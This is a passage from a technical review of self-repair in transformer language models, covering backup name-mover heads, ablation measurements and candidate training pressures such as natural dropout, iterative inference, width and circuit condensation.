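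The evidence, including some from Gong and colleagues, favours Ahmad and colleagues' view that the backups are not dormant. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which is what a slope predicts. They could also identify the backups without removing anything, by checking which heads' outputs rose and fell with those of the name movers across prompts. This gave an AUC of 0.93, almost as good as their own method. Their proof that a backup can be invisible in the intact model is correct, but it applies only to measurements of one head at a time and to a perfectly dormant backup, which these heads are not.

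Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" broadly. L10H7 also fits the narrower sense of the word, because it opposes the answer in the intact model. The backups, as a group, are better described as heads that the name movers partly suppress.

The name movers probably suppress the later heads by changing where those heads attend. An attention head's query weights help determine where it attends. Across the ten later heads, the better a head's query weights lined up with what the name movers write, the steeper its slope tended to be (rank correlation 0.82). The weights that determine what a head copies showed no such relation. With only ten heads, though, this evidence is suggestive at best.

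The objection about the size of the intervention has some merit. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose that mean ablation gives the two name movers. It was typically close to zero, as it should be, but it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. The straight lines bend outside that range, so an average over prompts mixes deletions with more drastic interventions.

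However, this doesn't explain the backups away. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four replacement values (zero, the average, a value from another input and random noise of a similar size), and the AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, so which heads respond does not seem to depend on which value is used.

How much the backups respond may well depend on it. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes imply that the five reliable backups gain a total of only 0.31 when the signal of two name movers disappears. Gong and colleagues measured a total gain of 1.11 across eight backups after zeroing three name movers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Gong and colleagues also measured direct effects, while the slopes include everything downstream. Still, the gap is so wide that it's unclear whether the backups account for a large or a small part of the repair on this task.

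Ahmad and colleagues also haven't shown that the response is exactly a straight line. On the name task, lines fitted at three doses predicted the heads' behaviour at two doses in between very well, with 38 of 40 averages within two standard errors. On the true/false task, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the doses in between about four times better than the fitted lines did, so those responses curve a little. They also say their results don't rule out a part that has no influence in the intact model and switches on after an ablation, though they didn't need one to explain these heads.

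### How much of this is the same signal computed twice

Normalisation, erasure and copy suppression produce self-repair without redundant computation. Normalisation only rescales, and an erasing unit or a copy-suppression head only stops subtracting. If these mechanisms accounted for all of a model's self-repair, the model would have no redundant copy of any signal.

The backup name movers are different because they supply more of the same answer and can apparently compute it from the same information. They are redundant in the sense that the network has more heads able to do the job than it fully uses. They are duplicates, computing the same signal at the same time in the undamaged network, only to the extent that they were already doing the job before the removal. Their contribution then was 0.57, about a third of the eventual 1.68. That is only a rough figure for the duplicated part, because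 one of the eight heads mostly copies the wrong name in the intact model, which lowers the total, and others may favour the right name for unrelated reasons.

Self-repair includes only changes, so that third is not part of it either. Self-repair consists of the other 1.11, plus the relaxed opposition and the rescaling.

No measurement described here gives the share of self-repair across a whole model that is replacement. Rushing and Nanda's three terms come close, and splitting each change in direct effect into lost opposition and new support would get closer. For example, if a head's direct effect goes from −0.4 to +0.1 after an ablation, 0.4 of the change is lost opposition and 0.1 is new support. Adding up the two kinds separately over all later heads and units would put an upper limit on how much of the repair could come from backups.

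## Other training pressures that could produce redundancy

Language models trained without dropout also compensate for damage, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed several other causes. Some would reward a network for tolerating damage, as dropout does, while others would make it tolerant only as a side effect of learning, by leaving spare or overlapping parts behind.

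Controlled training experiments support a few of these causes, but only for spare units and weak layers. The explanations for backup heads are all still conjectures.

### Damage that training might do by itself

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that tolerance to damage is useful during training because of an effect they call natural dropout. Each training step adjusts all the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of text, and this might occasionally break a part that had been working.

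Training responds only to the current loss, not to the risk of future damage, so the conjecture needs a few more steps to explain how a backup forms. Suppose an update breaks a head that copies names. The loss on sentences with names rises, and the next updates push other heads to copy names. If the first head later recovers, two heads can copy names.

This pressure could easily be very weak. The dropout penalty is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ would here be the share of training steps in which a part isn't working. If a part failed once every 10,000 steps and recovered after one step, the penalty would be about 1,100 times smaller than with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1. If each failure lasted 100 steps, it would be about 11 times smaller. So the conjecture depends on how often parts fail and how long they take to recover.

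There is some indirect evidence that heads lose their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. The heads that performed a given function sometimes changed, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. But the function moved between heads slowly rather than failing suddenly in one, and this doesn't show that a backup was ready beforehand.

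Compensation also occurs when heads are degraded rather than removed, which is closer to what a bad update would do. Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution to the right name fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's score fell by only 0.54. A network like this would lose little from a natural failure, but that doesn't mean such failures produced the tolerance.

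Testing the conjecture would take two experiments. The first would record every head's direct effect on a fixed set of prompts at each training step and count how often a head's effect suddenly drops. The second would train matched models without dropout and, in some of them, reset a random head's weights every few thousand steps. If the resets strengthened backups, and sudden drops occurred naturally about as often as the resets, natural dropout would be a serious explanation for redundancy.

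### Layers that finish what earlier layers left undone

Iterative inference is the idea that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the error that remains in it. If an earlier layer reduced the error less, later layers would reduce it more, so the network could tolerate damage even if training never rewarded that tolerance.

The idea comes from work on residual networks for images. If $h$ is the running total before a block and $f(h)$ is what the block adds, the loss after the block is approximately

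$$L(h + f(h)) \approx L(h) + f(h)\cdot\nabla L(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(h)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a block lowers the loss by adding a vector that points against it. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) argues that residual connections encourage blocks to do this. It also reports that the first few layers mostly form new features and the higher layers refine them. Belrose and colleagues found that nearly every layer of Pythia pushes toward lower loss, which is consistent with this account.

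A small example shows how this produces self-repair. Suppose the right output is 1 and each of three layers adds half of whatever is missing. They add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. Without the first layer, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The first layer had a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.125, so self-repair is 0.375.

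The same rule can make a layer oppose the answer in the intact network and support it in a damaged one. If earlier layers overshoot to 1.2, the next layer adds −0.1. If damage leaves them at 0.6, it adds 0.2. The layer's response to the damage follows a straight line, much like the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

Real layers have no access to the right answer, so they need another cue. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early part of the model writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first capable head does the task and writes a signal that it is finished. If that head is missing, nothing marks the task as finished, so a later head does it.

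They looked for such a signal by adding a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. In GPT-2 medium, one head contributed less to the right token when its input already contained its own output, and the drop was proportional to how much they added. They call heads like this self-repressing. Other heads were self-reinforcing and contributed more, which a "finished" signal doesn't predict. Some seemed to do a mixture of both.

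Some of the repression also has a simpler explanation. In the example Rushing and Nanda plot, they added three times the head's output, which can lengthen the residual stream considerably. Normalisation then shrinks everything else the head reads. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from this shrinking.

One backup head in GPT-2 small fits the account fairly well. Gong and colleagues found that the sixth head in layer 10 gives the right name an average attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model, although its direct effect is only 0.07. After they removed the name movers, its direct effect rose to 0.21. So this head finds the name whether or not another head has already copied it, and any finished signal doesn't turn its attention away completely.

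The main counterexamples are induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. Later parts of the network don't seem to compensate when these heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that their functions are so basic that the model always needs them and has dedicated heads for them. Other functions may be too complex for several layers to repeat. In the name circuit, for example, one group of heads keeps the name movers from attending to the repeated name, which only works if the heads run in the right order. Iterative inference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole network, even if it explains the last steps before the output.

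One could test whether iterative inference causes self-repair by training two models that differ only in whether they use an early-exit loss, which rewards accurate predictions from intermediate layers. LayerSkip uses such a loss but also drops layers during training, so neither model would drop layers. If the hypothesis is right, the model with the early-exit loss should compensate more fully when an attention head is removed.

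### Spare units in wide networks

A network larger than its task requires has spare capacity to compute the same signal more than once. This makes redundancy possible, but it doesn't explain why training would use the capacity that way instead of leaving it unused.

*Frivolous Units* illustrates the difference between redundant and removable units by building wide networks that compute the same function as a narrow one. One way is to add a copy of every unit and set the copies' outgoing weights to zero. Half the units are then redundant and can be removed safely. Another way is to add units whose activity is unrelated to that of the original ones and ignore their output. These units can also be removed safely, but they aren't redundant. A wide network could also compute the same function in a more complicated way that uses all its units.

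The paper reports that the number of redundant and removable units tends to grow faster than width in trained networks, but only in proportion to width in networks with random weights. Training therefore seems to add to the number of these units, although the paper says it is unclear how. The redundant units need not be exact copies of one another.

In a more controlled experiment, Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with narrower final layers. As the layer narrowed, a new classifier could do without a steadily smaller share of its units. With only eight units, the classifier needed more than 90% of them, which in practice means all eight. Because they changed the width and retrained, this is good evidence that width causes the kind of spread they measure.

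Their results for different architectures suggest why. The table's figures, calculated from the redundancy scores, show roughly how many randomly chosen units a classifier needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Units in the layer | Units needed, ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Units needed, 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 256 |
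| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet-50 | 2,048 | 102 | 1,024 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 |

The easier task needs between about 100 and 200 units even as the layer grows more than tenfold, so most of the extra width is surplus. The flowers task often needs many more units in wide layers, so the same width is much less redundant for it. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that this kind of redundancy is unavoidable in a sufficiently wide layer, which would also explain why dropout changed it so little.

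Depending on other training pressures, extra units can go unused instead of becoming useful copies. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on children's stories. In most of them, only a fixed number of units in each MLP layer could be active at once. With 16,384 units per layer and eight active at a time, 22.9% of the units were almost never active, even though training regularly restarted idle units with new random weights. This limit discourages copies because each active copy takes up one of the eight places.

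Results from language models are a bigger problem for the idea that spare capacity produces backups. Gupta and colleagues studied how Pythia models of different sizes respond to losing the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary and John task. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, without dropout. The larger models compensated less than the smaller ones, even though they had more heads and units to compensate with.

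| Measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Restored after the removed heads' contribution falls by 0.5 logits | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| What suppression heads subtract in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Loss remaining once suppression has weakened | 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other heads, in a test with a loss of about 0.8 logits | About 80% | About 9% |

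The smaller model slightly overcompensated. Much of its repair came from suppression heads that subtracted less once the retrieving heads were gone. The larger model had far less suppression to reduce, but its other heads also responded less. When Gupta and colleagues froze selected heads that did respond, they found that these heads still protected the output at every size, so the larger models do have backups, though these restore less of the loss.

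This also counts against a simple version of iterative inference, in which every layer removes a fixed share of the remaining error. If that were true, Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, would repair more than Pythia-410M, which has 24.

The result covers one easy task, and larger models may use their spare capacity on harder ones. Pythia's larger models are also wider and, in most cases, deeper. A cleaner test would change only the number of heads per layer, keep depth and training data fixed, and measure repair on several tasks of different difficulty.

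### Deep layers that add little

Normalisation can make layers removable even when they don't duplicate each other's signals. Most modern transformers, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, use pre-normalisation, which rescales the input to each block but leaves the residual stream itself unscaled. The stream therefore keeps growing as blocks add to it, and each later addition makes up a smaller share of the total.

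If every block adds a vector of length 1 orthogonal to the earlier ones, the stream has length 2 after four blocks and length 8 after 64. The next block's addition is half as long as the stream in the first case and an eighth as long in the second. The later block therefore changes the stream's direction less, and normalisation keeps only the direction.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of deep layers to this growth. In their analysis, the stream can grow much faster than in the example, and the deepest blocks then pass their input along almost unchanged. They slow the growth by dividing the normalised input of block $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$. Models trained with this change predicted text better, and their deep layers contributed more.

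They changed the scaling and retrained the models, so this is fairly direct evidence that the scaling causes weak layers, though not duplicates or backups. Weak layers could explain why researchers can delete some deep layers from models trained without layer dropping, since removing a layer that adds little does little damage. They don't explain why a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed.

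Deleting layers from matched models with and without the extra scaling would show how much of their tolerance comes from this source. If deep layers are removable only because they are weak, the scaling should make each deletion more harmful, and deleting several layers at once should do roughly as much damage as the sum of deleting each one alone. The experiment should measure logits to avoid the problem with error rates.

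### Noise, flat minima and weight decay

Each training step estimates the best adjustment to the weights from a small batch of examples, so it contains some random error. A common view is that this noise favours flat minima, settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Computing the same signal in several places seems likely to make a minimum flatter, because no single weight would matter very much.

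A calculation for the $k$ copied ReLU units used earlier to study weight decay suggests otherwise. Each unit has an incoming weight $a_i$ and an outgoing weight $b_i$, the signal is $s$, and the loss is the squared error. Adding up the curvature of the loss with respect to every weight gives, when the output is right,

$$\text{curvature} = 2s^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(a_i^2 + b_i^2\big)$$

The sum is the weight decay penalty, whose lowest value is 2 for any number of copies. The lowest curvature is therefore $4s^2$ whether the network has one unit or sixteen. With more copies, each weight has less effect on the output, but there are more weights to disturb. In this simple network, neither flatness nor weight decay favors copying.

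If the noise is instead proportional to each weight, with independent relative errors of variance $\rho^2$, the output's variance is about $2\rho^2 s^2/k$. This falls as the number of copies $k$ increases, like the dropout penalty. Whether noise favors redundancy therefore depends on the kind of noise training produces.

Noise can also produce copies for a different reason. If two units in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same adjustment at every step, so they stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that the noise in ordinary training can pull a network toward such arrangements, and that the pull increases with the noise. They also found units in trained deep networks that had become redundant or vanished.

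This is probably the best evidence that training without dropout can create true duplicates. These duplicates are units in the same layer whose outputs add up, so they can't explain backups that respond from a later layer. Thinking of them as protection is also a little misleading, because a network whose units have collapsed into copies is equivalent to a smaller network. Chen and colleagues describe the process as a simplification.

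Evidence on weight decay is thinner. In El Helou and colleagues' experiment on wrongly labelled digits, weight decay made almost no difference to robustness after 700 epochs. Patrawala and colleagues note that the opposition between neighbouring layers in OLMo grew during training even though weight decay was in use. One might have expected weight decay to shrink these opposing additions, since they look wasteful.

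None of these experiments measured whether optimiser settings change the self-repair of attention heads. One could train small language models without dropout, vary the batch size, learning rate and weight decay separately, and compare self-repair in models with similar loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both add noise, so if noise affects self-repair, both should change it in the same direction.

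### What the prediction task rewards

Wang and colleagues suggested that the training text itself might lead a network to learn parts with overlapping functions. Training would keep two heads because each is useful in different contexts, and their overlap in sentences about Mary and John would be a coincidence.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested one version of this idea with a copying task. A sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to predict D. They divided the tokens into four bands, from rare to common, and ran an automatic search for the connections the model needed for each band. Across five Pythia models, the search returned visibly different circuits for different bands, with larger circuits for rarer tokens.

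The differences had little to do with the bands. Connections that the search found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same band also gave different circuits. So these models, which were trained without dropout, seem to have several interchangeable routes for copying, and which ones the search finds is more or less arbitrary.

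This is evidence for redundancy but against one explanation of it, since the routes don't seem to specialise in rare or common tokens. The test can detect specialisation, because the same procedure found the difference when Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the model. But contexts differ in many ways other than token frequency, and Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in other text still fits the idea of overlapping contexts. Training matched models on text with and without those other contexts would test that idea more directly.

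#### Correcting overconfidence

The usual training loss could also produce parts that oppose each other, because it penalizes a model for being too confident as well as for being wrong. Suppose "Mary" is right in 90% of sentences of a certain kind and another name is right in the rest. The average loss is then lowest when the logit for "Mary" is about 2.20 above the logit for the other name. If the copying heads push this gap to 2.94, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 95%, and its average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.346. A later head that subtracts 0.74 from the gap brings the loss back to 0.325.

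Training could also weaken the copying heads, but that would worsen predictions in contexts where they raise the copied token's logit by the right amount. A separate head can lower that logit in some contexts and not in others. Like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, it would lower the logit less once a copying head is missing.

Gupta and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. They used each layer's running total to calculate how strongly the model favoured the right name. In the four smaller Pythia models, this preference overshot its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the last layer. The smallest model also had much more suppression than the largest. Across several stages of training, suppression was generally stronger when the overshoot was larger.

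The overshoot may be partly an artefact, because they normalised each layer's total separately. If unrelated content from later layers makes the stream 20% longer, the measured preference falls by a sixth even though nothing has subtracted from the name. The suppression is real, since they measured what those heads contribute to the final output. But they only observed the two quantities changing together, and they note that this does not establish that suppression develops to correct the excess.

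An experiment could vary how much correction the task needs by training one model on text in which a repeated pattern always continues the same way, and another on text in which it does so 90% of the time. If overconfidence causes suppression, the first model should develop less suppression and show less self-repair of this kind.

The opposition between neighbouring layers may have a related cause. Patrawala and colleagues found more opposition on tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other on a line break, compared with 7.6 on "sustainability". Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one opposing pair. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit. Their interpretation is plausible, but line breaks and digits differ from long words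 in many other ways, including how common they are.

#### Coping with errors in the text

Real text contains errors such as misspellings and missing words, so a model might learn to recover from bad input and become tolerant of internal damage as a result. Garg and Beck (2026) show in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* that a model can learn to recover from bad input without training on noisy text. They trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The model still got half of its answers right with 40% of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it could tolerate 90% corruption, with no measurable loss on clean sequences.

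These sequences are easy to repair because they repeat the same information. Any two neighbouring numbers in 2, 4, 6, 8 give the step, so a model can repair them without redundant components of its own. Similarly, the network with eight sensors learned to use an overlap already in its input.

Garg and Beck also disabled up to all eight heads in one layer at a time, and accuracy averaged across layers stayed close to normal. But the average could hide an important layer. In a ten-layer model, if disabling one layer's heads reduced accuracy to zero, the average would fall by no more than a tenth. Their two versions of the model could easily be used to test whether learning to handle corrupted input also produces self-repair. If it does, the version trained on corrupted sequences should recover better from the loss of a head.

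### Heads that learn the same job together

Redundant signals might also be left over from how networks learn. Early in training, no head copies names well, and the loss pushes every head that could copy them toward doing so. Several heads may start learning to copy names before any one of them does it well.

The network of copied units shows what happens next. Let each unit start with small equal weights $a_i = b_i$, and let $w_i = a_i b_i$ be its share of the output. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

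$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} \propto e\,w_i$$

where $e$ is the remaining error. Every share grows at the same relative rate, so the ratio between any two shares never changes. If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, they end at about 0.67 and 0.33 when the output reaches 1. The leading unit doesn't drive the other out, because both stop growing when the error is gone.

The two units compute the same signal at the same time only because both were available when the network learned the task. Nothing in this process rewards redundancy. Weight decay wouldn't remove either unit, and dropout would make their contributions more equal.

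In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how several induction heads form in small transformers trained on artificial data. They held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see what depended on what. Several of the resulting heads contributed to the same task, and their contributions added up. This matches the calculation reasonably well and shows that multiple heads for one task can arise in a simple setting.

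This explanation doesn't account for compensation, because heads whose outputs simply add up show no self-repair. It is more promising for the several name movers in GPT-2 small than for the backups in later layers. Tigges and colleagues also found that heads can change function during training, which suggests that the initial division of functions among heads need not last.

An experimenter could test the role of timing by adapting Singh and colleagues' method to the name task. The later heads would be switched off until the name movers work well, then switched on for the rest of training. If heads overlap only because they learn at the same time, the later heads should learn other functions. If they still learn to copy names, something in training must still reward a second copy or a backup.

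### Training that makes circuits smaller

If redundancy is mostly a leftover, further training should be able to remove it at little cost. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to perform one behaviour through as few connections as possible. A connection here runs from one head or MLP layer to a later one. The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much each remaining connection matters to the behaviour.
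2. Cut the weakest 30%, by replacing what they carry with values from a prompt that has a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

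Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same cutting procedure without an adapter left larger circuits in 29 combinations. Training the adapter without cutting connections left the behaviour as spread out as before. So the models could do the same job through far fewer connections, but neither ordinary further training nor searching alone achieved this.

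On the name task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit kept all three name movers and five of the eight backups. The method measures importance in the intact model, so it is likely to drop a head that matters only after damage. Dropping three backups is roughly what we would expect if the backups contribute little while the name movers work. Keeping the other five fits the evidence that the backups as a group already contributed something in the intact model.

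The smaller circuits also tolerated less damage. In circuits with at most eight connections, removing any single connection lowered accuracy by at least 5 points. In the larger circuits found in unchanged models at matched accuracy, typically no single connection had that large an effect. Across the eight models, cutting the whole condensed circuit while leaving every other connection open lowered typical accuracy on the name task from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the rest of the model did not compensate. Making the same cut in the original models would show whether they could compensate before they were condensed.

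Condensation monitors perplexity, but on Wikipedia text that it did not monitor, perplexity rose modestly, by a median of 9%. The redundant connections may have been useful on other text. Training an adapter on one narrow behaviour may also do some harm regardless of how many connections are cut, so removing redundancy did not necessarily cause the increase.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights forced to zero, so each unit had only a few connections. This made the circuits easier to understand, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but they were difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

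Korznikov and colleagues restricted activations instead. Their main model has 8,192 units in each MLP layer, of which only eight can be active at once. They looked for small sets of units that could reproduce individual predictions when every other unit in the MLP layers was set to zero. The median set had 12 units. For a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 units gave the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. Removing only those 11 left about 20% of the original probability, so the remaining units could only weakly substitute for them.

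This model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as an ordinary model's to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues also estimated the trade-off across all their models. By their formula, allowing 64 active units instead of eight would lower the loss by about 3% at the same width.
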